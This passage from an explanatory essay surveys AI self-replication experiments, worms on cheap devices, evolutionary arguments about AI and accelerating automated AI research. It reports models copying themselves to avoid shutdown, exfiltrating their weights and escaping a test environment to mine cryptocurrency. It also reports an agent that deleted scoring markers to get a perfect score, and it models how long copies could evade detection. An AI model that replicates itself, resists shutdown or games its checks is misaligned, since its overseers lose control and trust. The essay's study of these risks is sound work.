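| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
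| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. The samples are small, but chance cannot plausibly explain a rise from 2 successes in 36 to 29 in 36. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered this rise to be what was new about the work.

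The models improved mainly by becoming much better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine, rather than at hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6 did so in 97 per cent of them. But Opus 4.5 produced a working copy in only 6 of 37 runs, because it usually failed to get the copied model to answer. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how well these models would break into a properly defended computer.

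The researchers made the break-ins easy. Each target had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, had no defences, and stored login details where real systems rarely keep them. The agent also knew where to find the target. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly likened these test machines to soft jelly. Air and colleagues list the same limitations, but reply that hacking skill is advancing separately and that their contribution concerns what happens after the break-in.

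The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first target, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third, again without refusals. In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new round. At those rates, a chain with one attempt at each target would succeed on all three about once in a thousand tries.

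The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete an unattended chain. The researchers started it once, on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy had its own weights and the original instructions, and each attacked a target with a different weakness. The researchers had prepared all of the targets and pointed each machine to the next. They stopped the experiment after the third copy, which was working.

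### Small models on television boxes

Every machine in the Palisade experiments had a powerful GPU, but few computers on the internet do. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered cheaper hosts, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes. They work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI. They concluded that small models might be able to copy themselves across such devices within months.

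They based this on several separate experiments, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, from small hobby boards to specialised AI chips, and succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 text fragments a second, or somewhat under 20 words a minute.

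The researchers ran the replication test on eight simulated Android devices with an entrance they had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other, but it did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

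Models capable enough to spread are thus still too large for cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expected this to change soon. They extended the historical trend in the general ability of small models and concluded that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. But GLM-5.2 achieved that performance in a simplified test. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the researchers had removed some security steps, so a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to deal with those.

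Some people interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* doubted that small models would pose a threat soon. One software engineer said that models on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices, which had tripled since 2024, to push capable AI towards large cloud companies. But those prices affect what people buy, and a program that steals computing power doesn't pay for the memory.

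A copy on a television box would also work very slowly. Zhou and Freeman estimated that at the speed of their boxes, setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. An ordinary worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculated that even at the fastest of these speeds, a single agent would take 6,300 years to infect two million devices, about the peak size of the criminal network Kimwolf. Two million boxes running Gemma would have only about as much computing power as 40 data-centre GPUs.

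The figure of 6,300 years is misleading because a growing population shares the work. One copy becomes two million after 21 doublings, which would take less than 25 days at 28 hours each. This is a best case for the program, since it assumes that every copy finds a new device at once, never fails and is never removed. But slowness alone would not stop the program. The comparison with 40 GPUs is a better objection, since it suggests that even a very large population of this kind could do little demanding work.

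An investor newsletter from Banyan Hill describes another Anthropic experiment. Successive instances of Qwen3.5-9B tried to set up a model on unfamiliar hardware, and each received notes on what earlier ones had tried. The success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent after several generations. Qwen's weights stayed the same, so only the notes had improved.

### Whether models copy themselves unasked

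In nearly all of these tests, a person told the agent to replicate. This greatly limits what the tests show about whether an AI system would escape on its own initiative. The instruction matters little to the worry that criminals or governments will release an AI worm on purpose, because they can give the order themselves.

Models have sometimes tried to copy themselves without a direct order. In some trials by Pan and colleagues, a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people meant to shut it down and copied itself to another device first. Air and colleagues list further cases. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a group of computers. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developers would retrain it to comply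 with harmful requests. When then given an opportunity to copy out its weights, it did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose to 60 per cent. The two sets of findings are compatible, because the first came from tests in which researchers had given the models a reason to copy themselves and an easy way to do it. Without such a trigger, the models did not try. This is somewhat reassuring about present models in ordinary use, but if companies come to run millions of agents on long tasks, some will meet a similar trigger by accident.

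Refusals are also evidence about a model's tendency to copy itself. In the Palisade experiments, GPT-5.4 refused 56 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 62 per cent, although the rates depended on how the researchers worded the task. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can train it further to remove its refusals.

Telling a model to behave safely may not achieve much either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from Shanghai, found that explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents' behaviour shifted on its own. The report studied agents that gamed their targets or reused unsafe tools, so it is uncertain whether this finding applies to replication.

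### When a population of copies would persist

Suppose each copy makes one new copy a week and people find and remove it after three days on average. Its reproduction number is 3 divided by 7, or about 0.43, so the population dies out. A thousand such copies would make about 750 more before the last one disappeared. If removal took ten days, the reproduction number would be 1.43 and the population would grow.

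For a program that has to break into computers, the number is a product of three quantities:

reproduction number = suitable targets found per day × chance of success with each × average days before removal.

The Palisade experiments measured only the second of these, and on easy targets. Each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. For the time to removal, Air and colleagues cite a report by the security company Mandiant, which put the median time that organisations take to detect an intrusion at ten days. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded one time in three. At that rate, a copy that lasted ten days would have to find about three suitable targets in that time to replace itself. With a success rate of 6 per cent, it would need about 17.

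Nobody knows how easily an agent could find machines to copy itself to. A suitable machine must have a powerful GPU, enough storage and a weakness the agent can exploit, and the agent must be able to reach it. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test it. The number of suitable machines would also shrink as the copies spread, because owners who learn of a weakness repair it on machines the program has not reached yet.

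Ten days may be too generous an estimate for a program this large. In *Signals in the Noise*, one interviewee calls monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". That would catch an agent that depends on a remote model, but a copy that runs its own weights doesn't need to contact those companies. It does have to move the weights, and uploading 119 gigabytes would take more than 13 hours on a home connection that sends 20 megabits a second. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies other ways models might reproduce, such as training a successor. It concludes that the size of current models would make covert spread easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

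Air and colleagues are less confident about detection. Companies that work with AI routinely move large models, and the agents in their experiments transferred and installed the weights in different ways from run to run, so there was no single pattern to look for. *The Closing Window* also describes the most capable models as relatively small, and considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous one could run on an unmonitored group of computers. Whether a model is small enough to hide depends on where it is, since a hundred gigabytes is conspicuous on a home or office network but trivial in a data centre.

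Some of the Palisade agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of transferring them, although nobody had suggested this. A program that relied on this method would depend on an outside supplier, like a lunar factory that imports its chips, and Hugging Face could remove the file.

Computing power also costs money. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy that paid its own rent would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to fund further copies. None of the end-to-end experiments required an agent to earn money. A copy could instead steal computing power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs its model on the GPUs of the computers it infects. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, from researchers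 in China linked to Alibaba, that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. But stealing computing power tends to raise the owner's bills or slow the owner's work, which shortens the time before the copy is removed.

At Zhou and Freeman's estimated speeds, a copy that worked without interruption would have to survive for one to six days to replace itself, depending on the model. A company that rents out GPUs employs people to look for intruders, so it is more likely to notice a copy than the owner of a cheap household device such as a $55 television box, which hardly anyone checks while it still plays films.

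## Whether copying machines would evolve goals of their own

A reproduction number is an average, so it doesn't show differences between copies. If copies differ and pass their differences on, some lines multiply faster than others and come to make up most of the population, whether or not anyone wants them to. Darwin called this natural selection. It suggests that traits that help a machine multiply would become common among self-copying machines, and these could include neglecting or deceiving the people who built them.

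### Sociobiology on the Moon

The NASA team discussed this question in 1980 under the heading "Sociobiology of machines". Sociobiologists explain animals' social behaviour by how it affects the number of offspring they leave. Critics kept asking them to identify the genes for selfishness or distrust of strangers, which they could not readily do. Freitas and Gilbreath note that this difficulty does not arise with machines, because a machine's behaviour comes from a program that it can pass on. Sociobiology might therefore fit machines better than it fits animals.

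A factory left alone on the Moon would have to find its own materials, decide when to build duplicates, scrap worn-out machines and adapt its offspring to new sites, so programs would come to differ from one generation to the next. The simplest failure would be a machine that copies itself at the expense of its other work. Its offspring would inherit this behavior and might soon outnumber the machines that still do their jobs.

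Machines might also come to favour their own kind. Designers could have good reason to program a machine to repair others built like itself and dismantle those of other kinds. But the team argued that this behaviour would spread even if no designer had programmed it, because a machine that happens to help only its own kind leaves more of that kind.

Once machines give repairs and energy to others that look like relatives, a machine can benefit by faking the resemblance. The team expected machines to avoid close inspection, which would reveal what they were, and to rely on signals instead. A machine that gave a false signal could collect help it had not earned, or get close enough to take the other machine apart. Machines that could detect false signals would then do better than the "suckers" that kept servicing cheats. Selection could also favour helping unrelated machines, if they lived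 long, stayed in contact and depended on one another.

These arguments relied on analogy with animals, but a later simulation supported some of them. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer simulation in which short programs compete for memory and processing time. He started it with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and had the computer introduce random errors. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry lists other results that Ray had not programmed, including deception, arms races and parasites of parasites.

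### How fast a rare variant spreads

Suppose that ordinary machines leave 2.0 copies each per generation, and that a variant which skimps on its work leaves 2.1. The variant starts as one machine in a million. Its numbers relative to the rest grow by a factor of 2.1/2.0, or 1.05, in every generation, so it draws level after

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(2.1/2.0) ≈ 283 generations.

If the variant leaves 3.0 copies instead, it needs only about 34. The result depends only on the ratio, so it also holds if the population stays constant because machines wear out as fast as new ones appear.

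The time needed for 283 generations depends on the machine. The agents in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, so parity would take 6 to 12 days if they never ran short of targets. For television boxes, parity would take about 11 months at the fastest speed Zhou and Freeman estimated.

If lunar factories copied themselves once a year, a variant with a small advantage would need nearly three centuries to become common, and the factories would run out of room on the Moon first. It takes 20 doublings to reach a million factories, and there is room for only about 12 more. In those 12 generations, the variant's share would grow from one in a million to less than two in a million. Most of the selection would have to happen after growth had stopped, as new factories replaced old ones.

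### Hendrycks's version

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to commercial and military AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The agents he describes don't have to copy themselves, because companies, armies and private users copy, customise and imitate the ones that serve them best.

He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents vary because a bank and an army want different things from them. Later models resemble earlier ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments. Some variants spread faster because users drop the agents that do worse.

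Hendrycks points out that none of this depends on biology. The Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, does not mention genes. One way to write it is

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between the copies and the original. The first term, which uses the covariance of w and z, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average effect of changes introduced during copying. In the example above, the copies are exact, so the second term is zero, and the first raises the variant's share by about 5 per cent per generation while the variant is rare.

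To show which traits might spread, Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it does better when breaking the law would help. By similar reasoning, he expects competition between firms and between states to favor agents that mislead their users, gather influence and make themselves hard to switch off.

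Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, as when a lion kills cubs that another male has fathered. He does not claim that AI agents would have selfish intentions, but by this definition an AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and also applies the word to AIs that help people develop AIs that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand.

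That definition is so broad that a combine harvester would meet it, since combines replaced farm workers and sold well. Selection for selfishness in this sense is nearly certain but not very alarming. The prediction that agents will deceive people and resist shutdown is alarming, but supporting it requires evidence that those traits get an agent copied more often.

### Where new variants would come from

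Ray put errors into Tierra on purpose, whereas engineers design ordinary computers to avoid them. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the most detailed reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich asked what would replace mutation in AI systems. Cells initially miscopy about one DNA letter in 100,000, and proofreading and repair reduce this to roughly one in ten billion or fewer in organisms such as animals and plants.

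At one error per ten billion bits, a copy of the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiments would contain about 95 wrong bits. But software can catch these errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If the checksums of the original and the copy differ, the program copies the file again. With a modern 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 10^77 of passing, so anyone who wants exact copies can make random mutation negligible. In Palisade's unattended chain, the weights and instructions never changed, so there was almost no variation for selection to act on.

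However, people deliberately change AI systems all the time. Developers retrain them and users customise them. Agents can also leave notes for their successors, as in Anthropic's test. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

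According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, such systems could inherit what earlier ones had learned and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might identify the functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them.

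Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that natural selection works best on small changes in separate lines of descent, and that it weakens when developers borrow from one another and redesign whole systems. This is a good reason to doubt close analogies with animals, but it is not very reassuring, because borrowing and redesign also let a useful trait spread faster than it could by inheritance alone. Whether the trait is useful to people or only to the machine depends on what decides which variants get copied.

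### Selection by breeders

Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. People choose which dogs have puppies, and they often kill a dog that attacks them or prevent it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich object mainly that Hendrycks shows only that AI meets the minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, yet predicts the traits that wild animals evolve. In their terms, AI is still domesticated, because humans decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw, and deceit is a disadvantage if companies reject deceitful systems.

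In the earlier example, a variant that leaves 2.1 copies against 2.0 loses its advantage if people remove one in 21 of its copies each generation, or retrain them to lose the trait. For a variant that leaves 3.0, they would have to remove or retrain one in three. So breeders do not need to catch every copy, provided they can recognise the trait.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The danger would then come from the breeders' aims.

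Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that farmers bred animals for traits like fur colour and milk, which have little effect on whether humans can control them. They argued that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the cognitive gap that makes human control possible. Boudry answered that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. Neither comparison is very convincing. People also bred dogs for tameness, so they can select for controllability. A chess program can only choose moves, so the ease of controlling it is weak evidence that people could control an agent that runs commands on a computer and can tell when someone is testing it.

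An agent of that kind might behave well only while its developers were watching. Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular, because the agent would already need selfish aims in order to hide them. The agent would need aims its developers would reject, but they need not be selfish or have evolved. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, almost any aim gives a capable system a reason to keep running. Boudry finds this theory weak, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his argument, says it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. But the charge of circularity holds only if training cannot produce such aims in some other way. In some of Pan and colleagues' trials, systems copied themselves to avoid a shutdown, though nobody had selected them for it.

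The strength of selection by breeders therefore depends on what they can observe. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. For example, a system that does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, but would cause about 100 disasters in a million uses. This is a serious safety problem, but it doesn't show that natural selection would favour such failures, since a rare failure will spread through a population only if it also helps the system to get copied.

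Nobody controls all the copying of open-weight models. One company may select for docility while users of its model select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan, and he thinks their different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will turn out alike. That is plausible as long as their tastes do differ. If many of them reward the same trait, such as keeping users hooked, it could still become common even though nobody would defend it in public.

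### An experiment with self-modifying agents

In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a test of selection among AI agents. The system keeps an archive of programming agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the software around them evolves. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

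Müller and his co-authors think that methods like this are "edging closer" to an ecosystem in which no human sets the criteria. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests and the test scores largely determined which agents had offspring. He is right about who did the selecting, but the researchers also reported that one agent, which was being scored on whether it made up the results of software tools, got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect this. The researchers had selected for a high score, which was not quite what they wanted, and the agent could get one this way without caring about its own survival.

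### When copying escapes human control

Boudry and Friederich say a population goes feral when humans no longer control its reproduction. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing under these conditions over many generations would probably come to resist being switched off. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts Anatoly Dneprov's story *Crabs on the Island* (1958), in which an inventor releases a self-copying metal crab on a desert island so that competition for metal will produce better weapons. A large crab eventually kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

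Feral machines could do harm without being very intelligent. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of letting physical robots evolve, points out that robots only as intelligent as animals could be dangerous if there were many of them and they cooperated, as ants do.

Attempts to wipe out such a population could make it harder to control, just as heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Suppose each copy is replaced by two every generation, and people find and destroy 90 per cent of them. The population falls by four-fifths each generation and dies out. But if one copy in a million is a variant that people find only 10 per cent of the time, that variant grows by a factor of 1.8 each generation and outnumbers the rest after about six generations. It is best to act early, because a population of a thousand would probably not contain such a variant.

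Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably go feral one day and that people might never get rid of them completely. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. That record is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating and people write most of the new ones. A population of AI systems that produced its own improvements would be a different kind of threat, although defenders would also have AI.

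The natural-selection argument therefore needs more than Lewontin's three conditions. The copies must inherit differences that affect how often they replicate, and those differences must keep arising. Copying must either continue without human approval or depend on approval from people who cannot see the trait being selected. The copies also need enough computers or materials to keep replicating for many generations. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) sets a similar test for whether computers could evolve to become humanity's successors. They would have to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it.

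No experiment has yet combined all of these conditions in AI agents outside a controlled setting. The Palisade agents replicated with little variation, and the Darwin Gödel Machine varied but did not control its own reproduction. Müller and his co-authors, who want action now, agree that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". There is no accepted way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole system of agents around a model, because a model that cannot evolve by itself might become part of a system that can.

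Even if all the conditions held, the machines might not evolve goals in the ordinary sense, just as bacteria resist antibiotics without wanting anything. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true for a machine that starts with no aims, but AI agents already plan how to achieve the goals they are given. Selection would only have to favour agents that use some of that planning to keep running and copy themselves. A variant with a large enough advantage could become common within a few dozen generations.

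## Self-reinforcing automation and human dependence on machines

People could end up serving machines even if the machines never evolved aims of their own. Automation could accelerate beyond human control if each advance made the next one easier. People could also hand over so much work, a little at a time, that taking it back would do too much harm.

### Machines that make machines

The engineer James Albus wrote about "superautomation" in 1976, and Freitas and Gilbreath used the word for a country whose entire industry runs with hardly any human labour. They thought such a country would in effect be a self-replicating machine. Its industry already exists, so engineers would "only" have to replace the people in it, rather than fit the whole industry into a 100-ton seed.

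Suppose that each year the machines in such an economy produce goods worth 40 per cent of their own value, that half of these goods are new machines, and that a tenth of the existing machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10 per cent a year, and doubles about every seven years. In an ordinary economy this growth slows, because extra machines need operators and there are only so many people. If machines operate the machines, growth can continue until it meets another limit, such as ore or electricity. The rate stays at 10 per cent, though, because the machines become more numerous but no better at making machines.

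Freitas and Gilbreath worried more about the effect on people than about the growth rate. They expected the transition to superautomation on Earth to be "excruciatingly painful", whether or not anyone built a compact self-copying factory. They preferred to put the factories in space, where machines would not compete with an established workforce and new projects could occupy more people than before.

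### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". People now call the process recursive self-improvement.

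*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "unquestionably". A better designer may also face a harder problem, because earlier designers have made the easy improvements.

Suppose that AI systems take 12 months to double the efficiency of their own design, and that each doubling lets them do research twice as fast. If each doubling also requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), the third takes 6.75, and later ones keep getting shorter. These times add up to 48 months, so in this model efficiency becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

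The loop therefore runs away only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. Complete automation doesn't guarantee this. It also isn't necessary for a large speed-up, as METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

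return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1.

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Algorithmic efficiency and the research effort devoted to it have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. The last number is estimated at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The product then exceeds 1 if the middle number exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

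To estimate the figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is too little for a runaway. A runaway would need 15 per cent a point, or a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

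Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. They suspect fourfold is too high, which would put the real figure further below the threshold. But the calculation averages over a period when the effect of each extra point was probably rising, so the latest points may be worth more than 9 per cent.

### The evidence from Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

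In September Anthropic added a measure of who does the research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a piece of work if it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

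Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast. These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, but the models can be compared fairly because they all started from the same code.

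Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had several models propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

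METR investigated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, with access to the company's internal data, and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

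Anthropic had not previously claimed a sustained doubling. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's interval includes both 1.5 and 2, so the two estimates are compatible. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, from her reading of the findings and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed it.

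METR's estimate applies to "well specified tasks", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and outsiders cannot fully check the analysis because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

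A doubling of pace does not by itself show a runaway, because it could be a single step up to a faster but steady rate. Anthropic was also still increasing its computing power, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if computing power and staff stayed constant, and nobody has tried holding them constant.

Another of METR's findings could change the result of the calculation. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 per cent a point, research effort doubles in about five points. If the employees were right, and if their productivity were equivalent to research effort, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the new model scored less than five points above Mythos 5.

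Neither condition is likely to hold. METR has found that people tend to misjudge how much AI helps them, and research also requires experiments, which take computing power no matter how quickly someone writes the code. The employees' own figures are also evidence of this, because Anthropic's models were not improving nearly 12 times as fast.

### What could slow the loop

Speeding up part of a process helps only until the rest of it becomes the bottleneck. If training a model consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at improving, and progress then slows until it can improve the other parts. At Anthropic, code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people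 can review it.

Other bottlenecks could be shortages of data, chips for experiments, or electricity. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. Its evidence is newer than what Cunningham and colleagues had and comes from inside a company, but some of the analysis behind it is redacted.

An improvement also has to pass through testing, training and release before it can speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the loop, along with the gain from better AI and the growing difficulty of further progress. A longer delay would at least give people more time to notice what was happening.

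AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Computers can check automatically whether a program runs faster, but it takes years to find out whether a drug is safe or a school policy works. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in a safety research problem, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

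Before the latest figures appeared, experts disagreed about how much AI could speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that some saw AI research tools as a "mundane extension of existing software", while others thought extreme acceleration possible. The evidence since then makes "mundane" hard to defend, but it does not show that self-reinforcing automation will run away.

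### Subservience without a revolt

People could become dependent on machines even if neither loop ran away. The best-known version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a long passage by Kaczynski in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication.

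In the passage, as Wired (2000) printed it, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, without surrendering to the machines or losing a war against them. Society becomes so complicated that people can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently, and the machines are then "in effective control". By that time people depend on the machines so heavily that, in the words Joy (2000) quotes, switching them off "would amount to suicide".

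Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He expected a small elite to own the large machine systems and everyone else to become superfluous, because the elite would no longer need their work. This possibility gets less attention than the first, but it is closer to what researchers now discuss.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden breakthrough in AI or any hostile machines. Earlier researchers had mostly studied these areas separately. The argument can be set out in five steps:

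1. Machines do more and more of the work that companies, governments and other institutions need.
2. Competition punishes institutions that keep people in jobs machines could do better.
3. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent.
4. When institutions no longer need these things, people lose influence over them.
5. By the time people want to reverse the change, withdrawing the machines would cost too much.

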